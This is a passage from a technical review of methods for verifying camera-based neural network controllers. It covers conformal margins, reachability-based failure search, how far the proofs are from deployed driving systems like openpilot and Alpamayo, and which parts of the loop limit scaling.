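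The verifier computes reachable sets for the stand-in and then enlarges them to allow for its difference from the real controller. To measure that difference, Geng and colleagues divided the starting set into regions and ran both controllers from 60 random starting states in each. For each pair of runs, they recorded the largest gap between the two paths, then took the 58th smallest of the 60 gaps as the margin. By conformal prediction, the largest gap in a new random run stays within this margin with at least 95% probability.

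This applies to one random starting state, but the published theorem states with 95% confidence that the enlarged set contains the runs from all starting states. That doesn't follow from the argument, because two of the 60 measured gaps can exceed the margin.

The results fit the weaker reading. Geng and colleagues compared the verdicts with ten simulated runs per cell. For the car in the valley, the method verified 72% of the cells that were safe in simulation, but about one in 50 of its "safe" verdicts was wrong. For the other two systems, it verified 79% and 75% of the safe cells with almost no wrong verdicts. Verifying each system took 5.8 to 6.4 hours and 14,000 to 50,000 reachability calculations.

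With a margin on the command instead of the path, the verifier could verify only 41% of the safe cells for the pendulum and 27% for the car in the valley. It has to allow for the largest difference in the command at every step, and the effects add up over the run. A margin on the whole path includes only the difference that remains after the controllers have corrected for each other's deviations.

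A purely statistical method that used no reachable sets verified 66%, 47% and 67% of the safe cells in the three systems. The stand-in therefore adds a useful amount to the share of cells verified, but much of that share can be reached by sampling alone.

### Searching for failures

Another method looks for failures and doesn't claim to prove safety. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, place a grid of points over the state space, render the camera image at each point, and run the network once to get the command. They then calculate

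$$V(x,t)=\min_{\tau\in[t,T]}\,l\big(x(\tau)\big)$$

where $x(\tau)$ is the run that starts in state $x$ at time $t$, and $l$ is the distance to the unsafe region, negative inside it. If $V$ is negative, the run becomes unsafe at some point before time $T$. The calculation works backwards in time and gets the value at each point from its neighbours, so it doesn't have to simulate a whole run from every point.

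For the taxiing aircraft, the network received the 360×200 colour image from X-Plane. The state included position along the runway as a third variable, which gave just over a million grid points. The analysis took about 6.5 hours. For a wheeled robot in an office, with five state variables, the analysis took 6.5 days, six of them for rendering images and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from each of the 24 million grid points would have taken about 11,000 days. The robot's camera image doesn't depend on its two speeds, so about 55,000 distinct images would have been enough.

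The search found failures that would be hard to guess. At one point on the runway, the network mistook a side marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. With the marking covered, the aircraft stayed on course. Random simulation took 145 runs on average to find this failure. The robot drove into one particular wall, and its predictions improved after the wall was recoloured.

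A failure found this way can be confirmed by simulating it. An apparently safe area is much less certain, because nothing is known about how the network behaves between grid points. The taxiing grid had points every 22 cm across the runway, about as fine as the cells in the first taxiing proof, but that proof also covered every state in between.

### Sizes and guarantees compared

| Study | Image | Network | State variables | Computing time | What the result covers |
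|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | 512×256, colour | LaneNet | 3 | – | All runs whose estimates stay within the bound |
| Peper and colleagues | Grayscale | Position estimator | 2 | 5 min to build the model | A minimum chance of success |
| Geng and colleagues, 2023 | 64×64 | 10–12 convolutional layers | 2–4 | 5.8–6.4 h | A random start, with 95% probability |
| Chakraborty and Bansal, aircraft | 360×200, colour | Convolutional | 3 | 6.5 h | Failures found on the grid |
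| Chakraborty and Bansal, robot | 224×224, colour | Modified ResNet-50 | 5 | 6.5 days | Failures found on the grid |

These sizes can't be set directly against the 32×32 images of the braking proof, which covered whole sets of images.

### Two places for the same weakness

A fitted error bound holds only for the conditions in the data. A 1 m limit measured in clear weather is not guaranteed to hold in fog, and the 45 bad-weather runs show how much the errors can change.

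A defender can reply that a learned camera model has the same weakness in its training data. Akinwande and colleagues' training pictures, for example, contain no fog either, so an end-to-end proof with their model doesn't cover fog any more than the 1 m limit does.

The reply is right about new conditions, but the two methods still differ within the conditions they cover. An end-to-end proof checks the network's response to every image the camera model can generate, including any that cause a brief failure between two training images. A fitted bound can miss such a failure, and a contract that allows 1% of violations may exclude it by design. But the tests behind a fitted bound can use real camera images at full resolution, with details that a small camera model leaves out. The bound's error is also in metres, so engineers can check it on a test track, whereas the difference between a real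 and a generated image doesn't directly measure safety.

Both methods could miss the errors caused by the runway marking. The marking affects few starting positions, so a fitted bound might treat these large errors as rare exceptions. If the camera model never draws the marking, the verifier would not detect the errors, and the proof could succeed for an aircraft that leaves the runway.

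## The distance to deployed autonomous systems

Published figures for three driving systems show how far the proofs are from current practice. Comma.ai's openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance program that steers ordinary cars while a human supervises. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a family of open driving models that turn camera images into a planned path. Waymo operates driverless robotaxis and describes their sensors in some detail, but not their networks.

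### The published figures

The product page *comma 3X* lists three 1080p cameras on one of comma.ai's devices for openpilot. The driving network uses one wide and one narrow view (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Drive from a World Model*). It trains on generated images, which are in colour and have 256×128 pixels per view in the version comma.ai describes in *openpilot 0.11*. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an outsider's reading of the code, gives rates of 20 images and 100 control updates per second.

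The first Alpamayo model takes four frames from each of four cameras. It shrinks each frame from 1920×1080 to 576×320 pixels, according to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B*. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the model has about 11.08 billion parameters. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars (laser distance sensors), 6 radars and a set of microphones for its sixth-generation system. Waymo (2026) describes a 17-megapixel camera chip at the core of that system.

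| Measure | Largest in a camera proof | openpilot | Alpamayo 1 | Waymo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 1 | 2 used for driving | 4 | 13 | 2–13 |
| Image values per time step | 9,216 | 196,608 (in training) | 2.2 million | – | 21–240 |
| Network parameters | 1.73 million | – | 11.08 billion | – | 6,400 |
| Past images used | None | 10 time steps over 2 s | 3 per camera | – | Different in kind |
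| Vehicle's state variables | 4 | 6 for position and orientation | 4 | – | 1–1.5 |
| Other road users | 1, stationary | Real traffic | Real traffic | Real traffic | Different in kind |
| Other sensors | Exact speed | Radar, for speed control | The car's past motion | Lidar, radar, microphones | Different in kind |
| Control rate | 20 Hz (braking) | 20 Hz images, 100 Hz control | 10 Hz images | – | 0.5–5 |
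| Length of operation | 11.9 s (braking) | Hours | 6.4 s per plan | – | 300 per hour |

The first column combines the best values of several studies, so it flatters verification.

The network in a real car may be smaller than Alpamayo. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in the cloud, from which developers train smaller networks for the vehicle. But a network a hundred times smaller than Alpamayo would still have 64 times as many parameters as the largest verified one. The teachers are also growing. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) has 34 billion parameters, and running it normally with seven cameras uses about 76 GB of an H100's memory, which leaves almost no room for a verifier's bounds on the same card.

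### Where the gap is a number

The gap in image size depends a lot on the system. A single openpilot view has 98,304 values, only about three times as many as the largest images for which Estornell and colleagues computed reachable sets. The 16 frames that Alpamayo 1 takes in for one plan have 8.8 million values in total, 960 times the 9,216 in the table.

Deployed systems differ little from the verified ones in control rate or in how the vehicle's own motion is modeled. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the car with two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, and the cart-pole system also has four variables. The equations of motion are nonlinear for both the Alpamayo car and the taxiing aircraft.

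The gap in length of operation between proofs and deployed systems is large on paper. On its *comma four* product page, comma.ai claims that openpilot can drive "for hours" without intervention if the driver stays attentive. One hour at 20 images per second is 72,000 images, compared with 238 in the braking proof. An aircraft landing is much shorter. The simulated approach in *Refining Perception Contracts* begins 2,300 m from the runway and, at 40 m/s, takes just under a minute, about five times as long as the period the braking proof covers.

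If every run ends with the vehicle stopped or back inside the starting set, the same proof applies again from there, so it doesn't have to cover the whole hour step by step. The taxiing proof removed its time limit in a similar way. On a road, though, the starting set would have to include the traffic.

Arithmetic precision is another numerical gap, and it could matter more here than it did in the braking proof. The memory figures for Alpamayo 1 assume BF16, a 16-bit number format. Near 60, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.25 apart, about 65,000 times as far as in 32-bit arithmetic, so a proof about exact real numbers describes a BF16 network much less closely than a 32-bit one. This spacing doesn't translate into a 25 cm error in the distance to an obstacle, because a network doesn't store that distance as one number.

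### Differences in kind

In all the end-to-end proofs described so far, the controller computes each command from one current image. Openpilot's network combines image features from the last two seconds, at five time steps per second. Its next command therefore depends on the car's past and current positions, so the verifier has to include that history in the state. For a system with two state variables, ten time steps make 20 numbers. The equations of motion link each position to the next, but a box that bounds each number separately ignores those links. A verifier would have to preserve the links across several periods, as unrolling does.

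Other road users are a harder problem. Each moving vehicle needs about four variables, so describing a car and five others takes 24. Dividing each variable into ten intervals would give $10^{24}$ cells, as many as for the free-flying aircraft. Real planners allow for more traffic. *tensorrt vad*, the documentation of an open driving model, lists 300 slots for detected objects.

Those vehicles also have drivers, and no equation gives their next move. A verifier can allow for any physically possible acceleration, say from −8 to +3 m/s². One car's possible positions then span 22 m after two seconds and about 50 m after three, so the computed set soon blocks the road. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how people drive. Goff and colleagues face the same difficulty when simulating driving from recorded video, because a neighbouring driver should react if the simulated car swerves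 towards them, but the recording can't change.

Lidar and radar each need their own sensor model, which must be linked to the camera model because the readings all depend on the same scene. These sensors might also make some proofs easier. If a lidar measured the distance to an obstacle with a guaranteed error of a few centimetres, the verifier could use that limit directly instead of bounding the output of a perception network. The braking proof already treats speed this way, assuming zero measurement error. The difficulty would then be proving that the lidar had measured the right object.

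When a controller chooses between separate options, a verifier has to follow a branch for each option it can't rule out. In NVIDIA's training data, each driving clip has at most one of seven speed decisions, such as yielding or following, and at most one of eight steering decisions, such as a lane change. Counting "none" as an option for each, there are 72 combinations. End-to-end proofs have handled a few options before, as with Habeeb and colleagues' drone, which chose between left, straight and right. But before planning a path, Alpamayo generates its reasoning as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The size of its output layer implies about 156,000 possible tokens at each position. A slight change in the image can change one token, which may change the rest of the text and the path. If two tokens remained possible at each of just 20 positions, a verifier would have to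 follow about a million texts.

The benchmarks' equations also leave out the delay between image and action, applying each command to the state in which the camera took the picture. NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds for *Alpamayo-R1* in road tests. In that time, a car at 30 m/s moves about 3 m, or five cells of the braking grid. The delay is easy to model, because the commands still waiting to take effect can become extra state variables. At 20 Hz there would be two of them, which would double the braking car's state dimension.

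### What a developer can make smaller

Openpilot is evidence that low resolution can be enough for some tasks. Its training images have 1/63 as many pixels as a 1080p frame, and networks trained on images of this size steer cars on public roads. In grayscale, one view would have 3.6 times as many values as each image used by Geng and colleagues.

How much the camera image can be shrunk depends on how far away the car has to recognise things. The benchmark's stopping distance from 30 m/s is roughly 60 m, and at that distance a car 1.8 m wide spans about 1.7°. In an image from the front camera on NVIDIA's recording vehicles, which has a 30° field of view, that car would be about 5 or 6 pixels wide if the image were reduced to 96 pixels across, and fewer than two if it were reduced to 32. A function that only works below 10 m/s needs about 6 m to stop and could use a much coarser image. By contrast,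 Waymo claims that its sensors cover up to 500 m.

The network can also do without memory if another sensor supplies the information it would get from past images. For example, a network needs at least two frames to estimate the car's speed from images, but the car can measure its speed at the wheels. Written reasoning and random sampling are also optional. Alpamayo turns random starting values into a path in ten steps, running a 36-layer network at each step. A developer could fix the starting values, or train a small network to produce the path directly.

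Hardware can also narrow the range of images a proof must cover. Waymo's cameras have built-in cleaning systems, so a proof for such a camera might reasonably cover a few raindrops but not a layer of mud, provided something detects when cleaning fails.

A small braking network can do without lane markings and road signs, but it still has to handle whatever vehicles appear ahead, however they move and whatever they look like. A smaller image may lose some detail, but it still varies with light and weather. The learned simulator behind openpilot gives an idea of how much there is to represent. It has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of video, or about 750 million time steps, while the camera model for the colour braking proof has 29,000 parameters and was trained on 13,056 frames. The simulator also represents each pair of views with 16,384 numbers, which start as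 random noise, whereas the camera models in the braking proofs have one to four latent variables. A verifier couldn't simply use the simulator in place of a camera, because the simulator was built for training, where an occasional bad image does little harm, and it predicts from past images instead of from a state.

### What a proof of emergency braking would cover

The most plausible use of today's proofs is to verify a small braking network that can overrule a large planner. A verifier could let the planner request anything the car is able to do and prove that the braking network still stops the car in time. The same proof would hold whether the planner had a million parameters or 34 billion.

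The existing braking proof doesn't show this yet, because its car has no accelerator and always slows down, and that slowing alone makes about 3,770 cells safe. A car whose planner holds its speed at 20 m/s covers 60 m in three seconds. With the accelerator as a free input, safety in those 3,770 cells would also depend on the images, and the verifier would have to bound the networks there too.

If someone repeated the proof with an accelerator, it would cover one kind of accident, a collision with a stationary vehicle straight ahead, for the speeds, distances and images in the model. It would not cover a car that pulls out 20 m ahead when the controlled vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, because stopping takes 25 m even under full braking. Only the planner could prevent that collision, by slowing down earlier, and the proof doesn't cover the planner's choices.

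A controller that always brakes fully would meet the standard requirement in every cell where stopping is possible, but on a motorway it would endanger the cars behind. The 3.5 m limit that Geng and colleagues set on the final distance partly excludes such a controller, but their scene always contains an obstacle. A usable braking function would also need a proof that it does not brake when the road is clear, and the set of images showing a clear road is larger and harder to define than the set showing one parked car.

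Lane keeping is the other obvious candidate. In the field test of Goff and colleagues, the network only steered, while a conventional cruise control with radar set the speed. On an empty road, this is nearly the same problem as taxiing, because the network controls only sideways position and heading. The developers tested three versions of the network in a simulator, each from 24 starting conditions, and the results show why it matters to test the whole loop. The version trained only on recorded drives had the smallest average error on new recordings, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394 for the two trained in simulated loops. But it settled properly in the lane in only 5 of the 24 tests, while the other two did so in all 24. A proof would cover every position and heading in a range instead of 24 starting conditions, but it would not cover interactions with cars in the next lane.

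## Which part of the loop limits growth

A proof for a system like openpilot would have to handle larger images, larger networks, more state variables and a longer horizon all at once. The main studies report different obstacles to this growth.

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (also titled *Action-Guided Reachability*), Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trace most of the slack in their computed sets to the bounds on the camera model and the controller. Cai and colleagues call multi-step error the primary cause of the unresolved cells in the braking grid. They also warn in an appendix that verification time could grow exponentially beyond two state variables. Akinwande and colleagues write that "the main obstacle is modeling the environment", and also describe attention as an open problem.

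These statements can all be true because they concern different problems. Geng and colleagues measured how wide the computed sets are, while Cai and colleagues counted cells without a verdict. Akinwande and colleagues want a camera model that captures the variation in real images and is still small enough to bound. Even if a verifier reached a verdict on every cell, its camera model could still fail to capture that variation. The best evidence on what limits growth comes from experiments that change one part of the loop or the proof and keep the rest fixed.

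### Separating the images from the motion

Geng and colleagues took ten starting boxes in each of their four systems and computed three versions of the reachable sets over 20 steps:

1. The sampled set is the smallest box around 4,096 simulated runs at each step. It stands in for the true set.
2. For the second version, they ran the networks on a dense grid of states (64×64, for example) at each step and took the smallest and largest action. With this nearly exact range of actions, only the equations of motion add slack.
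3. For the full version, the verifier bounds both the networks and the motion.

If $W$ is the width of a set, averaged over the steps and the state variables, the share of the slack that comes from the networks is

$$\eta=\frac{W_{\text{full}}-W_{\text{exact actions}}}{W_{\text{full}}-W_{\text{sampled}}}$$

For the pendulum, the motion alone made the sets 4.6 times as wide as the sampled ones, and the full sets were typically 18.6 times as wide. The networks therefore account for about 80% of the excess width (14 of 17.6 times the sampled width). Their share averages 71% over the individual boxes. In the other three systems, where the motion added little, the full sets were 1.03 to 7.8 times as wide as the sampled ones.

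The networks' average share over all ten boxes ranged from 67% for the cart-pole to 78% for the braking car. The share was larger in larger boxes, but the average for each box size comes from only about three boxes, and the share varied a lot among small boxes. For the smallest braking boxes, the mean was 62% with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

The formula doesn't fully separate the two causes. Even an exact range of actions doesn't show which action goes with which state, so the toy controller's intervals double at every step. The formula would assign all of that excess to the motion, although the motion is a single addition.

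The formula also errs in the other direction, because it attributes to the networks the extra slack that loose actions cause in the motion. Geng and colleagues didn't run the reverse experiment, with exact motion and loose actions, so the size of this overlap is unknown.

The experiment also treats the camera model and the controller as one block, so it doesn't show which adds more slack. Estornell and colleagues studied the camera side separately, using their cut-out camera model. The pixel bounds were widest around the parts that move most, such as Acrobot's second arm, and recombining the objects added little slack. This suggests that movement within the picture matters more than the number of objects, but they judged this from a few example images and gave no figure for the controller.

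Geng and colleagues conclude that the bounds over large cells are loose mainly because of the camera, so a verifier should split cells along the variables that change the pixels instead of tightening the bounds on the motion. That seems right for the four systems they tested, which all have small networks, a camera model with one image per state, and a horizon of only 20 steps.

### Changing one part at a time

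The table lists the comparisons that come closest to changing a single part.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis method | Grayscale braking networks, 20 Hz | Unresolved cells fell from 3,868 to 0 | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Control rate, from 20 to 10 and 5 Hz | Braking networks, grid, method | Unresolved share fell from 38.7% to 7.4% and 3.5% | Cai and colleagues |
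| Both networks, from convolutional to attention | 10 Hz, grid, method | Verified cells fell from 5,739 to 5,707; time rose from 374 to 3,609 hours | Cai and colleagues |
| Perception network, from convolutional to large attention | Colour camera model, about 10 GPU-hours | Verified cells fell from 120 to 10 | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Camera model, from GAN to one image per state | Controllers, verifier, starting boxes | Safety-margin ranges became 1.9 to 69 times narrower | Geng and colleagues |
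| Bounding method, from intervals to linear | Car in the valley | Unresolved share fell from 27.49% to 0.94% | Geng and colleagues |
| Splitting rule | Four-variable cart-pole, linear bounds | Unresolved share fell from 27.46% to 8.18% | Geng and colleagues |

The grayscale braking result rules out the GAN as the reason 3,868 cells were left unresolved, because the same GAN produced the images before and after the change.

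The new analysis differed from the old one in several ways, though, and an earlier run with the tool CLIPPER helps separate their effects. CLIPPER also follows sets without rounding them to grid cells, but it settled only 11 of the open cells in which the car has to brake.

Dropping the rounding was therefore not enough for the cells where the images matter. The later procedure also adjusted the linear bounds at every step, cut cells into up to 144 pieces and used far more computing time. These measures mainly tighten the bounds on the networks. The procedure did not need to split undecided units into cases, and Akinwande and colleagues switched that option off for the grayscale run. Cai and colleagues had proposed joining several steps as a remedy for multi-step error, but this settled only three cells.

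Cai and colleagues were nevertheless right about their own method. Changing the control rate removed most of the unresolved cells, while changing both networks at 10 Hz hardly affected the count and increased computing time almost tenfold. With the grid method, rounding limited how many cells got a verdict, and the networks limited how fast it ran. Without the rounding, the networks limit both. All this evidence comes from one benchmark with two state variables, and a lower control rate also changes the system.

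#### The colour benchmark

On the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the image generator and the perception network at the same time, so their success alone can't show which replacement mattered.

In their test of three perception networks, the small camera model ran with an attention network of the original size. The original pair differed mainly in its camera model, so it was the original camera model that exceeded the memory. With the small camera model, changing the perception network changed the number of verified cells twelvefold, as the table shows.

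This explanation applies to their procedure, since Cai and colleagues did analyse the original generator at 10 Hz. Running the original generator with the convolutional perception network would complete the comparison.

The grayscale benchmark lacks a similar test. Akinwande and colleagues trained a grayscale camera model with 30,000 parameters that reproduces the test frames better than the GAN does, but they report no verification results for it. Running the same procedure with this model, and changing nothing else, would show how much harder verification becomes when the images are more faithful. Until then, the claim that modelling the environment is the main obstacle rests on an argument about what a proof should cover, and the verification results provide little evidence for or against it.

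#### Narrower sets and actual verdicts

Geng and colleagues removed the latent variables, but they also replaced the whole GAN with a different network trained in a different way, so the narrower ranges are the combined effect of both changes.

Verdicts also improved less than width did. In the first version of the work, which used star sets, the new camera model raised the provable share of successful cells from 76% to 85% for the cart-pole and from 76% to 93% for the pendulum. For the mountain car, the published scores don't match the description in the text, so the comparison is unclear.

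Making a set ten times narrower changes a cell's verdict only if the set overlapped the unsafe region before and no longer does. The number of cells where this happens depends on the safety margin as well as the camera model.

The system is unchanged in the last two rows of the table. For the car in the valley, which has two state variables, better bounds removed nearly all the unresolved area. With four variables, the choice of cuts also mattered, and for the braking car it mattered far more than the switch to linear bounds. This contrast comes from a single study.

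### When only one measure grows

#### Resolution

More pixels make each calculation larger but don't change the number of starting cells, as long as the bounds stay equally tight. The memory or time needed for a single calculation is then likely to be the first limit.

The camera model of Akinwande and colleagues has eight grids at full image resolution just before its output. To store a complete table of coefficients between two layers of that width, a verifier would need 0.27 GB at 32×32 pixels, 4.3 GB at 64×64, 69 GB at 128×128 and 1.1 TB at 256×256. The 128×128 table would nearly fill an H100 with 80 GB of memory.

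128×128 isn't a firm limit. Tools usually avoid complete tables, and a different design can use narrower layers, as the 96×96 decoder of Geng and colleagues does.

The premise that the bounds stay equally tight as resolution increases is weak. Estornell and colleagues tended to get looser bounds at higher resolution, but couldn't tell whether the resolution was the cause. If it was, larger images would also need smaller cells, and the total time would grow faster than the pixel count.

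#### Network size

A larger perception network first raises the time per cell, as both comparisons with attention networks in the table suggest.

The test with the colour camera model stopped after about ten GPU-hours, so it can't show how many cells the large network would leave unresolved with unlimited time. For the camera model, memory can run out before time does, as it did with the original colour generator.

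#### Time horizon

Following a set for twice as many steps takes about twice as long, which is a modest cost. The more serious question is whether the set stays small enough to be useful. A simple model of its computed width is

$$w_{k+1}=a\,w_k+b$$

where $b$ is the slack added in each step and $a$ is the factor by which the computed width grows or shrinks. Suppose $b$ is 1 cm and the set starts as a single point. With $a = 0.9$, the width never exceeds 10 cm, however long the run. With $a = 1.1$, it reaches 57 cm after 20 steps and about 1.4 km after 100.

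The computed value of $a$ can be much larger than its true value in the loop. For the toy controller, the true value is 0 and the computed value is 2. In such a case, the overestimate makes the proof fail long before running time becomes a limit.

Braking avoids much of this difficulty because every run ends. For a vehicle that keeps moving, the unlimited-time results with a learned camera model come from the taxiing benchmark, which uses very small images.

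#### State dimension

With a uniform grid, the number of cells becomes the limit almost immediately. Cai and colleagues mention exponential growth, which follows from counting cells, but they tested no system with more than two variables. Geng and colleagues tested two four-variable systems, and adaptive cutting avoided much of this growth in only one of them.

Even in those systems, only two variables change the picture directly. A system with four or six such variables would have more cells and a wider range of images in each cell. No published proof with a learned camera model covers that case.

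### When everything grows together

The grayscale braking proof took 1,043 GPU-hours. Enlarging the image to 64×64 pixels would multiply that time by 4, if time grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Using a large attention network would multiply it by about 12, as in the colour test, and doubling the number of steps would multiply it by 2. With all three changes, the proof would take roughly 100,000 GPU-hours.

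Adding a third state variable with 100 divisions multiplies that by another 100, to about 10 million. This variable alone has a slightly larger effect than the other three changes combined. With only 10 divisions, it would contribute a factor of 10, which is less than the attention network contributes.

Multiplying these figures, which come from different experiments, ignores the likelihood that the changes make each other worse. More slack per step forces the verifier to use smaller cells, and a longer horizon gives the slack more time to build up. No study has increased two of these measures in steps while holding the others constant, so the size of the interaction is unknown.

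The calculation also shows why it is hard to rank loose network bounds and high dimension as separate limits. Loose bounds force the verifier to use narrower cells, and each added variable increases the computation that narrower cells require. Tighter bounds on the networks therefore help more as the number of state variables grows.

In the systems verified so far, which have two state variables in the image, the networks that generate and read the image will most likely limit growth first. If all the measures grow together, the number of cells soon accounts for most of the computation. How quickly this happens depends on how tightly the verifier can bound those networks. The system's motion becomes a limit later, except in systems like the pendulum, where enclosing the sets in boxes already overestimates them by a lot.

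A more realistic environment adds to the same problem. Cai and colleagues expect that wider latent ranges, more latent variables and generators that produce video will require verification to scale further. Suppose the generator has one latent variable for the sun's altitude, and a developer adds one each for rain, dirt on the lens and the colour of the car ahead. If the verifier divides each of the four variables into ten ranges to keep the bounds tight, a grid of 10,000 cells grows to 100 million.
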